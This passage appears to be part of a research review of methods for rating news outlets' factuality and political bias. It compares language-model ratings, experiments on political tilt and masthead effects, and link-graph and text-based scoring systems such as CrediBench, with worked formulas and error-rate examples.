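Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, also broke the job into separate questions, but asked GPT-3.5 about the outlet by name, relying on its training data. They wrote 18 questions about the outlet's attitude to public figures, its position on issues such as immigration, and the accuracy of its reporting. For political bias, they added the 16 policy areas that MBFC uses, including taxes, abortion and gun rights, with MBFC's descriptions of the left-wing and right-wing positions. They then trained a second program to predict MBFC's label from GPT-3.5's answers.

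It predicted the right level of factual reporting, out of three, for 80.6% of outlets, compared with 57.1% for always guessing "high". It predicted political leaning (left, centre or right) correctly for 93.5%. GPT-3.5 got only 51% right when asked to rate factual reporting directly from the outlet's name, so the detailed questions seem to draw out more of what the model has learned. Part of the gain must again come from training the second program on MBFC's labels.

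Mujahid and colleagues also tried giving models summaries of five articles along with the outlet's name. The best model, Llama 3 70B, then rated factual reporting correctly for 68% of outlets, compared with 56.5% from the name alone. For political bias, its accuracy fell from 87% to 75% when the summaries were added. The comparison is rough, because the figures with summaries appear to come from only about 100 outlets. Still, the drop is plausible, because five articles give little evidence of an outlet's politics if most of them are about other things.

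Relying on what a model learned in training works best for famous outlets. Mujahid and colleagues found more errors for less popular sites and for those outside the United States. When Eldifrawi and colleagues adapted this method and applied it to their 300 sites, it was right about factual reporting for 85% of them, and most of its errors were among the 30 new sites.

Checking the organisational criteria requires facts that are often in neither the articles nor the model's memory. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) had models write short reports on an outlet's owner, funding, known biases and failed fact checks, and compared them with MBFC's reports. GPT-3.5 recovered 22.7% of MBFC's facts from memory and 26.1% with Google searches. These figures are somewhat too low, because the automatic comparison gave MBFC's reports only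 84.1% when scored against themselves.

Schlichtkrull examined ten of the search-assisted reports by hand and found that they most often omitted names, such as the editor's. Current AI agents can open a site's own pages and look up company records, so they would probably find many more of these facts, at least where the owner has published them.

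## Asking a language model to rate an outlet by name

The simplest way to get a reliability score from a language model is to give it an outlet's web address and ask for a number, without collecting articles or writing criteria. Chatbots may already do something similar when they choose among search results. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) notes that, according to leaked instructions, developers tell popular chatbots to consider the credibility of sources when they search the web. It is unclear how the models apply this instruction.

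### Where the answer comes from

Yang and Menczer used the same prompt to ask nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate a website's credibility from 0 to 1, return −1 if they had no knowledge of the site, and add a short explanation. GPT-4o rated reuters.com 1.0, and its explanation described Reuters as well established and known for accurate reporting.

GPT-4o produced this score without reading any Reuters articles. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models condense descriptions of an outlet in their training text. Those descriptions may include the expert ratings themselves. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) found signs of this in a study where three openly available models rated outlets and gave reasons. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B named Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) or AllSides in 1.8% of its explanations, Llama 3.3 did so in 0.04%,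 and Mixtral never did. These figures don't show how much the models rely on expert ratings, because a model can repeat a rating without naming the rater.

If a model was trained on MBFC's ratings, comparing its ratings with MBFC's is partly a test of memory. Remembered ratings are also of limited use, because anyone can look up MBFC's current rating of an outlet and the reasons for it, and a model has no ratings to remember for outlets that no expert has rated. Relying on training text also leaves the scores open to manipulation. Yang and Menczer warn that someone could set up fake review sites to plant descriptions of news outlets in the training text.

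### Refusals, errors and agreement with experts

Yang and Menczer asked nine language models to rate 7,523 websites that had a combined expert score from Lin and colleagues. Only 3,077 of the sites (41%) received a rating from every model. Among models from the same company, larger ones more often replied that they lacked information about a site, especially a less popular one.

Smaller models answered more often but made more mistakes. When the researchers checked 200 sites by hand, they found that models sometimes rated a site they had failed to identify, or confused it with another. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A refusal is much less harmful than such a mistake, because a person can then rate the site, whereas a score for the wrong organisation looks like any other score.

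The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the experts'. The models may share errors, as human raters can, because they probably learned from much the same text.

The figure of 0.50 probably understates the models' accuracy somewhat. For little-known sites the combined expert score is largely a statistical prediction, and even a perfect rater would disagree with it where the prediction is wrong. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found much higher correlations with MBFC, from 0.80 to 0.84 for 27 American outlets and from 0.86 to 0.93 for 20 German ones. But these outlets were well known, and two of the models had cited MBFC by name.

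The higher figures are not evidence of progress from newer models. The much older GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 in Yang and Menczer's test, the same as the average of the nine newer models. (On similar data, it had been slightly less accurate than a system that used links between websites and social media posts.) The far more recent GPT-5.5 did poorly when Eldifrawi and colleagues had it rate sites from memory.

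### Measuring political tilt

A model that gives left-leaning outlets higher scores than right-leaning ones is not necessarily biased, because the outlets may differ in quality. In Yang and Menczer's data, experts also rated left-leaning outlets higher on average. The researchers therefore subtracted the expert rating from the model's:

bias score = model's rating − experts' rating

They then compared the average bias scores of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. They classified the outlets using an existing measure of who shares each site on Twitter, based on more than half a million accounts matched to American voter records. This gave them 2,683 sites.

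Suppose experts give left-leaning outlets an average rating of 0.80 and right-leaning ones 0.50, while a model gives them 0.85 and 0.45. The gap in the model's ratings is 0.40, but 0.30 of it also appears in the experts' ratings. The average bias scores are +0.05 for left-leaning outlets and −0.05 for right-leaning ones, so the model's tilt to the left is 0.10.

By this method, all of the nine models except GPT-4 and o1-mini had a statistically significant liberal tilt when Yang and Menczer gave them no political instructions. The size of the tilt is harder to establish because the paper compares models by t-statistics, which measure how clearly two averages differ, not by how much. With 2,683 sites, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

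Subtraction also does not fully separate tilt from quality. A model with no political leaning could exaggerate every difference between outlets by a third, placing each outlet further from the overall average of 0.65 than the experts do. Its ratings for the two groups would also be 0.85 and 0.45, and the method would give the same liberal tilt of 0.10. This is a realistic possibility, since Wenzel Neves and colleagues observed that their models' ratings were more spread out than the experts'.

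A better method is to compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that experts consider equally good. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) did a rough version of this in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*. They gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models correctly labelled 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but some also mislabelled many of those it considers reliable, including GPT-4o mini (32%) and Llama 4 Maverick (35%).

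To test for political bias, Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew 40 outlets at random from each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard verdict. Among the reliable outlets, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. But NewsGuard's "reliable" category runs from 60 points to 100. If more of the right-leaning outlets in it score just above 60, a strict but impartial model would also reject more of them. Matching outlets by their exact scores would have shown whether this explains the difference.

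Both studies suggest a tilt against right-leaning outlets, so there probably is some. Loru and colleagues attribute it to associations in the training text rather than to a political preference, though either would put an honest conservative newspaper at a disadvantage. Extremist language and misinformation often occur together, and a model may mistake ordinary conservative journalism that uses some of the same words for either. When the models listed the homepage words that had decided their verdict, "trump", "biden" and "deep state" came up often for outlets they rejected.

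These measurements also depend on the experts being even-handed, which many conservatives dispute. They come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so today's leading models may well have a different tilt.

### Assigning the model a party

Yang and Menczer also told each model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican, then asked for the ratings again. All nine models favoured right-leaning outlets as Republicans, and all except o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones as Democrats. As Independents, four models still had a liberal tilt, though weaker than as Democrats, and the other five had no significant tilt.

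This is stronger evidence than the default tilt, because only one sentence of the instructions changed while the outlets and the expert ratings stayed the same. It also suggests that the default tilt is not just exaggeration of differences in quality, since there is no obvious reason why a model should exaggerate less when told to be an Independent.

Ratings from the Independent role were also closer to the experts' than the default ratings were. Averaging the ratings from all three roles worked about equally well. Both methods are easy to apply, but the improvement was limited.

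An operator could also use the same sentence to introduce a political bias by adding a party identity to the instructions, and a reader who saw only the scores couldn't tell. The bias could also be unintentional. Yang and Menczer warn that models tailored to a user's views might rate sources accordingly, so a Republican and a Democrat who asked the same chatbot about the same newspaper could get different answers.

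### Comparisons with voters, and with other countries

Wenzel Neves and colleagues added surveys in which people from different political camps had rated the outlets, because comparing models with experts doesn't show whose opinions the models resemble. The table gives the rank correlations for the credibility ratings of the 27 American outlets.

| Group | With the three models | With MBFC |
|---|---|---|
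| MBFC | 0.80 to 0.84 | – |
| Democrats | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Independents | −0.05 to 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Republicans | −0.24 to −0.01 | −0.47 |

The models' ratings were much closer to MBFC's than to those of any group of voters. Since Democrats agree with MBFC and Republicans do not, Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning only because they follow the experts. That could explain why the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, but not the tilt that Yang and Menczer measured, because they had already subtracted the experts' ratings.

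The figures for Independents look inconsistent. If two rankings each have a correlation of nearly 0.8 with MBFC's, they must have a correlation of at least about 0.2 with each other, yet the models' correlation with Independents was close to zero. The researchers used MBFC's scale of factual reporting for the comparison with MBFC and the survey's scale of trustworthiness for the comparison with voters, so the models probably answered two different questions. If so, the models ranked the same outlets quite differently depending on the wording, and part of the gap between experts and voters in the table comes from the difference in questions.

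In Germany, the models and all seven political camps in the survey largely agreed on which outlets were left-wing or right-wing, with correlations of 0.89 or higher. They agreed much less on quality. No model's credibility ratings correlated significantly with those of people on the conservative right or of people who reject mainstream media, but MBFC's didn't either. The models' credibility ratings also showed no consistent lean to the left. Llama's were closer to those of the liberal right (0.57) than to those of the liberal left (0.45), although with 20 outlets this difference could be due to chance.

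*Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) repeated Yang and Menczer's test in Bangladesh. Nine models and 32 people from journalism and media studies, many of them young, rated the country's 20 most popular outlets. The results were similar, with an average correlation of 0.72 among the models and 0.45 between models and people. Prama and Islam also report that six of the nine models favoured outlets aligned with the Awami League, one of the country's main parties.

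The evidence for that last finding is thin. The human raters classed 19 of the 20 outlets as independent and one, Prothom Alo, as aligned with the Awami League, so by their labels the comparison depends on a single newspaper. The models also labelled the outlets' politics themselves, but those labels and the credibility scores both come from what the models learned in training. A model that has learned to associate a respected newspaper with a party will seem to favour that party.

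### Do models judge outlets or imitate judgement?

Loru and colleagues argue more broadly that models can reach the same verdicts as experts by a completely different process. In their view, experts apply standards to evidence, while models reproduce associations between words. They call the result "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification.

When a model is given only the name "reuters.com", there is nothing to examine, so its rating comes from memory almost by definition. A NewsGuard analyst who had to rate Reuters on the spot would also answer from memory. The claim that a model rates an outlet from memory is more interesting for models that can read its pages.

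Reading an outlet's homepage helped the models little. On F1, which combines precision and recall, Gemini scored 0.78 with only the web address and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models may have ignored much of what they read, or an outlet's reputation and its homepage may usually support the same rating, so that reading the homepage adds little information.

The other main evidence is an experiment comparing people with AI agents. Fifty Italian adults with no training in assessing sources chose five of six criteria and ranked them by importance. Each person then looked at six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, scored the site on the chosen criteria and decided whether it was reliable. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. The comparison covers 27 sites, because some others blocked the agents.

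Gemini and the participants both ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini also ranked disclosure of a site's owner highly, but participants often put it last. They cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. Gemini identified every site that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but it also rejected many reliable ones, including 77% of the sites that the participants trusted. The participants' judgments were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's.

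This shows that Gemini and untrained people give weight to different criteria, but not that Gemini merely imitates judgement while people exercise it. The weight Gemini gave to ownership was closer to that of professional raters than the participants' was. Even if agreeing with NewsGuard for the wrong reasons is a sign of imitation, disagreeing with it is little evidence of judgement. A comparison with trained analysts would have been more informative. The participants also had only 15 to 20 minutes for the whole session, and rushed people tend to rely on impressions.

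The models' explanations can't settle the question either, because the reasons a model lists may not be what produced its answer. Loru and colleagues are fairly careful about this in places, writing that models "may rely" on associations. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues with less caution, on theoretical grounds, that language models complete patterns and do not form beliefs at all. If that claim follows from how the models are built, no experiment with news outlets could count against it, and it would not help predict when a rating will be wrong.

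In practice, it matters more whether the rating changes when the evidence changes. If Brown Brothers Media buys a respected site and fills it with generated articles, a model will keep giving the site its old score unless it bases its rating on the articles rather than the name.

### When the name and the text disagree

To find out which of these a model does, researchers have to set the name against the text. Liao and Cao did this in the newspaper study described earlier. They wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named sources and public records, and the other had anonymous sources and sensational phrasing. They put both versions under trusted and distrusted mastheads and asked the same model as before, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the page came from a credible news source. They measured its answer in log-odds:

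credibility = model's score for "Yes" − model's score for "No"

A value c corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−c) for "Yes", so a value of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely. Their average results, converted to probabilities, were as follows.

| Masthead | Well-sourced article | Article with warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 99% | 83% |
| Distrusted | 27% | 1% |

The text clearly affected the model's answer, but when the text and the masthead conflicted, the answer followed the masthead. Overall, the masthead had about 1.8 times as much influence as the quality of the sourcing. When the researchers asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answer depended on the text and hardly at all on the masthead, so the model had noticed the poor sourcing.

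The masthead affected the rating more than the text did in five of the seven models tested. A bare web address could have the same effect. In one family of models, its influence relative to the text rose from 0.24 in the smallest version to 3.13 in the largest. A byline or a quoted authority had little influence in any model, so the models were responding to the outlet's identity rather than to every sign of authority.

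Most of what the model had learned about the eight outlets was reasonable, and its ranking of them had a correlation of 0.88 with MBFC's. But it overrated the Daily Mail, giving a probability of about 81% that the paper was credible, while MBFC gives it a low rating.

Liao and Cao also looked for the point inside the model at which the masthead affects the answer. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, 28 in this case. The researchers ran the model on two pages that differed only in the masthead, copied the internal activity at one layer from the first run into the second, and measured how far the answer moved:

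transfer = (answer after copying − original answer) / (first page's answer − original answer)

A transfer of 0 means copying the layer's activity made no difference, and 1 means it reproduced the whole effect. Transfer was close to 0 for about the first 60% of the layers, then rose sharply at layers 19 to 21. A model from another family showed the same pattern at a similar depth. But the researchers copied activity only at the last position in the text, where the model produces its answer. The experiment therefore shows where the outlet's reputation starts to affect the answer, but the model may store that reputation elsewhere.

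The masthead and the quality of the text affected the answer through the same layers and with about equal efficiency, but the masthead had more influence because it produced a larger change in those layers. This result doesn't fit either side of the dispute very well, since the model did use the evidence in the text but gave too much weight to what it had learned in training.

A supposed author's nationality can also change a model's verdict. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, published in Science Advances, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. The study's preprint reports that all four agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to "a person from China". The reasoning model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had the largest drop, about 6% overall and 24% for statements on international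 politics. According to the University of Zurich, Spitale concludes that models should assist reasoning but never act as judges. The study did not test news outlets, but it suggests that hiding the publisher's name is not enough to prevent bias if an article's byline or place of origin remains visible.

It is unclear how easily a developer can correct this. Simple instructions often failed in the twelve-model study mentioned earlier, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* by Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026). But in Liao and Cao's study, a single sentence telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the override of the text by the outlet's name by 89%, compared with 41% for directly adjusting the model's internal activity. The instruction may have worked so well because the test articles differed in obvious ways, such as whether their sources were named.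 A false story with invented but named witnesses would look well sourced, and ignoring the outlet would remove one of the model's few grounds for doubting it.

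## Estimating reliability from links and page text

A rater can also judge an outlet by the sites it links to and the sites that link to it. Journalists link to the reports they use as sources, so careful outlets mostly link to other careful outlets, while conspiracy sites often link to one another. If outlets tend to be about as reliable as the sites that link to them, a few thousand expert ratings could be enough to estimate scores for many thousands of unrated sites.

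A single link is weak evidence of a site's reliability, because a newspaper may link to a false story in order to correct it. Simple counts of links are weak evidence too. In *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) found a correlation of only 0.09 between a news site's reliability and the share of its incoming links that came from .edu addresses, most of which belong to American universities. Methods that work have to combine information from the whole network.

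### Earlier systems

The first large attempts to score outlets automatically hardly used links. In *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources*, Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2018) collected 10 to 100 articles from each of 1,066 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) had rated. They calculated 141 properties of each article, such as its readability and use of emotional words. They added information from the outlet's Wikipedia page, Twitter account, web address and traffic, and trained a program to predict whether MBFC rated the outlet's factual reporting as low, mixed or high.

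The program was right for 65% of outlets, compared with 51% for always answering "high", and its macro F1 was 59.9. Article text was the most useful input, with a macro F1 of 58.0 by itself. Traffic made no difference. Using only whether an outlet had a Wikipedia page, the program was right for 59% of outlets.

Two years later, Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2020), in *What Was Written vs. Who Read It*, switched to BERT, an early language model, to analyse the articles and added data on the outlets' audiences. On 864 outlets, macro F1 for factual reporting rose to 67, from 61 for the 2018 system. For political leaning (left, centre or right) it reached 85, although the researchers had made this task easier by excluding outlets that leaned only slightly left or right. Audience data improved predictions of leaning but not of factual reporting. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the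 Bias of News Media* (2021) explains that factual reporting is harder to predict because somebody has to check the claims against other sources.

These systems also depended on data that many outlets lacked. Only 61% of the 864 outlets had a Wikipedia page, and 49% had a YouTube channel. Social media companies have since restricted access to their data, and the service that supplied the traffic figures has closed. When Burdisso and colleagues wanted to run the older systems on a larger set of outlets, they could no longer collect the data they needed. Links are easier to obtain because anyone who downloads a page can read them.

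### How scores spread along links

Burdisso and colleagues built a link graph from news articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, using the August collections from 2019 to 2022. The graph contains 17,057 English-language news sites and 909,354 links. All the hyperlinks from site s′ to site s count as one link, whose weight P(s′,s) is the share of s′'s hyperlinks that lead to s.

The method imagines a reader who moves between news sites by clicking on links at random. The reader gains a point on reaching an outlet that experts consider reliable and loses a point on reaching one they consider unreliable. The reward r(s) is therefore +1 for a known reliable outlet, −1 for a known unreliable one and 0 for an outlet without a label. An outlet's score ρ(s) adds up the points from all the routes that lead to it:

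ρ(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′,s) ρ(s′)

The sum covers every site s′ that links to s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of sites further back along a route.

Suppose site C has no label, a known reliable outlet sends 30% of its links to C, and a known unreliable outlet sends 10%. If no other site links to those two outlets, their own scores are +1 and −1. With γ = 0.4, C's score is:

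ρ(C) = 0 + 0.4 × (0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × (−1)) = 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08

C counts as reliable because its score is above zero. If half of C's links go to another unlabelled site, D, and no other site links to D, D's score is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.016.

The program sets every score to zero, then recalculates them all until they stop changing. The scores settle because each link multiplies a label's influence by γ, so a label two links away has a weight of γ². The best values of γ were between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.2, a label two links away has a weight of only 0.04, so an outlet's score depends almost entirely on its immediate neighbours.

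The weights can produce odd results. A small site that sends 30% of its links to C influences C's score more than 100 large newspapers combined, if each sends 0.1%. The formula also adds contributions instead of averaging them, so the score partly measures how well known an outlet is. An outlet with many reliable neighbours scores higher than an equally accurate one with few.

### Incoming and outgoing links

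Burdisso and colleagues also tried a forward-looking version, which scores an outlet by where its own links lead:

ρ(s) = Σ P(s,s′) [r(s′) + γ ρ(s′)]

If C sends 40% of its links to reliable outlets and 5% to unreliable ones, and those outlets' own forward scores are zero, C gets 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. A content farm that rewords Reuters reports and links to the originals could score just as high. Unreliable sites can freely link to reputable ones, perhaps to make a story look well sourced, but they have much less control over whether reputable sites link to them. This is probably why the forward-looking version did worse.

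The researchers tested each version by hiding the labels of a fifth of the outlets, scoring those outlets using the remaining labels, and repeating this for each fifth. The labels came mainly from MBFC, with others from Wikipedia's list of sources, lists of fake news sites and NewsGuard. The table shows macro F1, multiplied by 100. In the last column, outlets of mixed quality count as unreliable.

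| Method | Without mixed outlets | With mixed outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "reliable" | 48 | 44 |
| Forward-looking | 62 | 62 |
| Backward-looking (the first formula) | 79 | 75 |
| Investment | 81 | 76 |

The investment method did best, though its lead over the backward-looking formula was not statistically significant. It divides each labelled outlet's score among the sites the outlet links to, then divides each site's total among all the outlets that link there, in proportion to the links they supplied. An unlabelled outlet therefore gets a good score if it links to the same sites as reliable outlets.

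The investment method therefore also depends on an outlet's own outgoing links, so these links may still be informative despite the poor result of the forward-looking version. Carragher and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a program that learns from examples how to combine information about a site with information about the sites it is linked to, and found outgoing links more useful than incoming ones. They suggest that outgoing links may better reveal the intentions of the people who run a site, because those people control them. They also say the result may reflect their data, which included only ten linked sites in each direction and so covered a larger share of a typical site's outgoing links than of its incoming ones.

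A macro F1 of 81 still leaves many errors. The test without mixed outlets had 1,630 reliable outlets and 166 unreliable ones. The investment method found about 102 of the unreliable outlets and wrongly flagged about 44 reliable ones. Its accuracy was 94%, but labeling every outlet reliable would have scored 91%.

Link-based and text-based methods flag different outlets. Among 400 outlets from the 2018 collection, the backward-looking formula flagged only unreliable or mixed outlets, but it found just 39% of them. Burdisso and colleagues found 67% by flagging any outlet that either the formula or the 2018 system rejected. About a third of the outlets flagged this way were reliable, so the combination is better suited to raters who check the results by hand than to those who block sites automatically.

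### Agreement with NewsGuard's ranking

Burdisso and colleagues also compared their scores with the 0-to-100 NewsGuard scores they had access to, which covered 85 outlets. The rank correlation for the backward-looking formula was 0.80 when the program used the tested outlets' own labels and 0.67 when the researchers removed them.

The second figure, 0.67, is a better guide to the method's usefulness, because the method is meant for outlets that have no label. If an outlet has a label, the formula adds +1 or −1 directly to its score, which usually matters far more than anything its links contribute. The test then mostly measures whether the labels agree with NewsGuard. NewsGuard had judged 60 of the outlets reliable and 25 unreliable. Giving the 60 one score and the 25 a lower one would produce a correlation of about 0.79 without using any links.

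Part of that 0.67 comes from the sites' prominence. PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search ranking, had a correlation of 0.54 with NewsGuard's scores, even though it measures only how well linked a site is and uses no reliability labels. Using the labels seems to raise the correlation, but with at most 85 outlets, the size of the gain is uncertain.

Links can also be used to predict an outlet's political leaning. Sánchez-Cortés, Burdisso and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Media Landscape*, applied the same methods to the same graph. They predicted high or low factual reporting with a macro F1 of up to 88, and left or right political leaning with a macro F1 of up to 78. They suspect the method may have picked up how long a site has existed, which earlier research found useful for identifying disinformation sites. Age and politics may therefore both influence a link-based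 reliability score. If the known unreliable outlets are mostly on one political side, an honest outlet on that side could score lower because of its neighbours in the graph.

The same study reports an accuracy of 78.6% on political leaning, better than any entrant in a 2023 research competition. The official test had 102 outlets, and no whole number of correct answers out of 102 gives 78.6%. The researchers probably scored only the outlets that appeared in their graph, so their result is not strictly comparable with the entrants' results.

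### CrediBench: links, text and time

Kondrup and colleagues combined links and page text on a far larger scale. Their dataset, CrediBench, has monthly snapshots of the web, each with over 40 million domains and about a billion links. They analysed the snapshots from October to December 2024 and tried to predict Lin and colleagues' combined expert score, which runs from 0 to 1.

The researchers first used a language model to convert each site's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A graph neural network produced a second list from the links. It started with random numbers for each site, repeatedly mixed them with those of the site's neighbours, and learned the mixing that best predicted the expert scores. The researchers joined the two lists, averaged them over the three months and trained another small network to turn the result into a score. They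 tested it on domains whose expert scores they had left out of training.

| Information used | Mean absolute error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the mean) | 0.167 | 0.546 |
| Name only | 0.162 | 0.765 |
| Name and web search | 0.158 | 0.719 |
| Links | 0.128 | 0.763 |
| Text | 0.118 | 0.506 |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 0.611 |
| Links, text and three months of data | 0.107 | 0.515 |

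The best combination has an average error 36% lower than that of always guessing the mean score. Its typical error is about half the distance between the scores of Fox News (0.53) and Breitbart (0.30), though for at least one outlet the error was half the length of the scale. The estimates are accurate enough to separate Reuters from a site that mostly publishes falsehoods. They are much less suitable for blocking every site below a fixed score, because many outlets near the cut-off would be on the wrong side.

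Text was the most useful single source of information, as it had been in 2018. Adding links reduced the error from 0.118 to 0.111, and adding the earlier months reduced it to 0.107. But a site's pages usually contain its name, so some of the text's apparent value may come from information about the outlet in the language model's training data.

The comparison with a model that saw only the name shows that the model's scores were a poor substitute for the experts' scores, but not that it knew almost nothing about the outlets. Kondrup and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a small model that is no longer current, and it declined to rate 19% of domains without web search. It also was not trained on the experts' scale, whereas the other systems learned from thousands of expert scores.

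Because the expert scores for little-known sites are largely predictions themselves, a system can also gain accuracy by reproducing their mistakes.

Link patterns also become outdated quickly. About half of the domains in the three monthly snapshots appeared in all three, but only 19% of the links did. In a separate task, classifying domains as credible or not credible, a network trained on October's links was right for 73% of domains in October and 47.5% in November. The accuracy of a network that also used text fell only from 81.4% to 81.2%. A rating service that relied on a network trained on links alone would have to retrain it every month. The formula of Burdisso and colleagues needs less refitting because γ is its only adjustable number, but somebody still has to collect the new links and keep the labels up to date.

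### What CrediBench's yes/no labels measure

For that second task, Kondrup and colleagues assembled 662,575 domains with a yes/no label for credibility. Their best system reached an accuracy of 85%, but this is little evidence of how well it rates news sites, because about 98% of the labels come from collections made for detecting phishing, where criminals imitate a bank or another trusted organisation to steal passwords. (The counts for the separate types add up to more than the stated total, and the share is 94% if that larger sum is used.) Many of the domains in these collections are legitimate sites, included for comparison. Fewer than 5,000 labels come from lists about misinformation.

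A program can become very good at recognising phishing sites without learning anything useful about false-news sites, because the two have little in common. A phishing site may exist for a few days and needs only one convincing page, while a false-news site may publish for years, attract regular readers and exchange links with similar sites.

Kondrup and colleagues tested how well a system trained on one type of label classified domains from the whole mixture. A system trained on all types was right for 77.4% of domains, and one trained only on phishing labels for 76.4%. Training on misinformation labels alone gave 47.1%, worse than tossing a coin. The small number of misinformation labels doesn't fully explain this, because an even smaller set, based on Wikipedia's list of sources, gave 66%.

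The test covered all types, so the 47.1% mainly measures whether a program trained on false-news sites could recognise phishing. It does not show that the system failed on misinformation sites. Training on phishing labels and testing only on news outlets would be more useful for news ratings. Until somebody reports that result, the 0.107 on expert scores is the better evidence of what CrediBench can do for news.

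### The new-site problem

Link-based methods work least well on new sites. A new site may have no incoming links, in which case the formula of Burdisso and colleagues has nothing to add up and gives a score of zero. They recommend treating this zero as "unknown", but their yes/no test counts every outlet with a score of zero or less as unreliable. A service that copied this test would reject all new sites without incoming links, including honest ones. It should therefore store the amount of evidence along with the score.

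The problem affects more than the newest sites. Burdisso and colleagues found 67% of their 2,446 labelled reliable outlets in their graph, but only 12% of the 1,425 unreliable ones. Some of the missing sites had probably closed, since Carragher and colleagues found that more than half the domains on unmaintained blocklists from 2017 to 2019 were dead. Common Crawl may never have collected news from others. The accuracy figures cover only the outlets in the graph, so they exclude most of the known unreliable sites.

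The other studies deliberately exclude poorly connected sites. Kondrup and colleagues removed domains with fewer than three links. Carragher and colleagues dropped every site with fewer than 10,000 incoming links, mainly to remove dead sites, but this also removed more than 500 live ones. They conclude that a site needs a substantial history before anyone can trust their method's prediction. Graph neural networks don't solve this problem because, as Eldifrawi and colleagues point out, a site with no connections gives them no data to use.

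A new site has text and outgoing links from its first day. The investment method can use the outgoing links, but the site's owner chooses them. Text is more promising. The text-only version of CrediBench performed almost as well as the best combination, though every site in that test was prominent enough for experts to have rated it. Eldifrawi and colleagues' test on 60 sites is better evidence for new sites, because half of the 60 were new and the model did not see their names.

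Registration records and security databases offer other clues. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combined two lists of problematic sites with each domain's age, its popularity, how often fact-checkers had dealt with it and whether Google had flagged it as a security threat. Most of these signals help little with a new site, because it has no audience yet, fact-checkers have not reached it, and it is as young as any honest new site. A security warning may come early, but it is about harmful software or fraud, and a site can publish false news without either. All 2,672 domains in the dataset are also on lists of fake, unreliable, mixed, conspiracy or satire sites, so the dataset can't be used to test whether age or popularity separates good outlets from bad ones.

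Links can still help raters find sites they have never heard of. Carragher and colleagues started with 1,179 known unreliable sites and identified 270 other websites that linked heavily to several of them. They then followed those websites' other links, reasoning that a website that promotes known unreliable sites probably promotes unknown ones too. Automatic filters removed sites that did not look like politically extreme, unreliable news, leaving about 2,000 candidates.

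The researchers checked 200 candidates by hand. About 42% were not news sites, but 83% of the rest had mixed or worse reliability. The method works well for producing a list for human analysts but poorly for blocking sites automatically. It also reproduces the slant of the starting list, and 80% of the news sites it found were American. It again required 10,000 incoming links, so the sites it found, though previously unrated, were not necessarily new.

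Some apparently new sites are existing sites that have changed their name and address. In 2019 the owners of YourNewsWire, which fact-checkers had repeatedly identified as a source of misinformation, moved it to a new address and renamed it NewsPunch. A link-based method would treat the new address as a separate site with no record. If the old address redirects to the new one, a rater can transfer the old score. This would have worked for the 4% of candidates checked by Carragher and colleagues that redirected to newer domains.

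When a company like Brown Brothers Media buys a respected site, it also acquires the links that other websites made to the old publication. Carragher and colleagues observe that incoming links often outlast the content that earned them. The purchased site would keep a good link score, while a score based on recent articles would fall. A rating service that calculated the two scores separately could send the site to a human analyst if a gap suddenly appeared between them.

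## Misclassification and deliberate evasion

A program that rates news sites will pass some unreliable ones and flag some reliable ones. The share of its flags that are wrong depends heavily on how rare unreliable sites are among those it rates.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In a hypothetical example, a rating service scores 10,000 sites, of which 1,000 are unreliable, and its program correctly classifies 85% of the reliable sites and 85% of the unreliable ones. It flags 850 unreliable sites, but also 1,350 of the 9,000 reliable ones, so only 39% of its 2,200 flags are correct.

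The service can set a stricter threshold and flag only the sites with the worst scores, or have people review every flag. The table is based on the assumptions that the stricter threshold catches 60% of unreliable sites and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones, and that reviewers judge 95% of the flagged sites correctly.

| Method | Unreliable sites flagged | Sound sites flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
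| Program alone | 850 | 1,350 | 39% |
| Stricter threshold | 600 | 180 | 77% |
| Program and human review | 808 | 68 | 92% |

The stricter threshold misses 400 unreliable sites instead of 150. Human review works better, but at two hours per site it would take 4,400 hours, more than two years' work for one person. The reviewers also never see the 150 sites the program missed.

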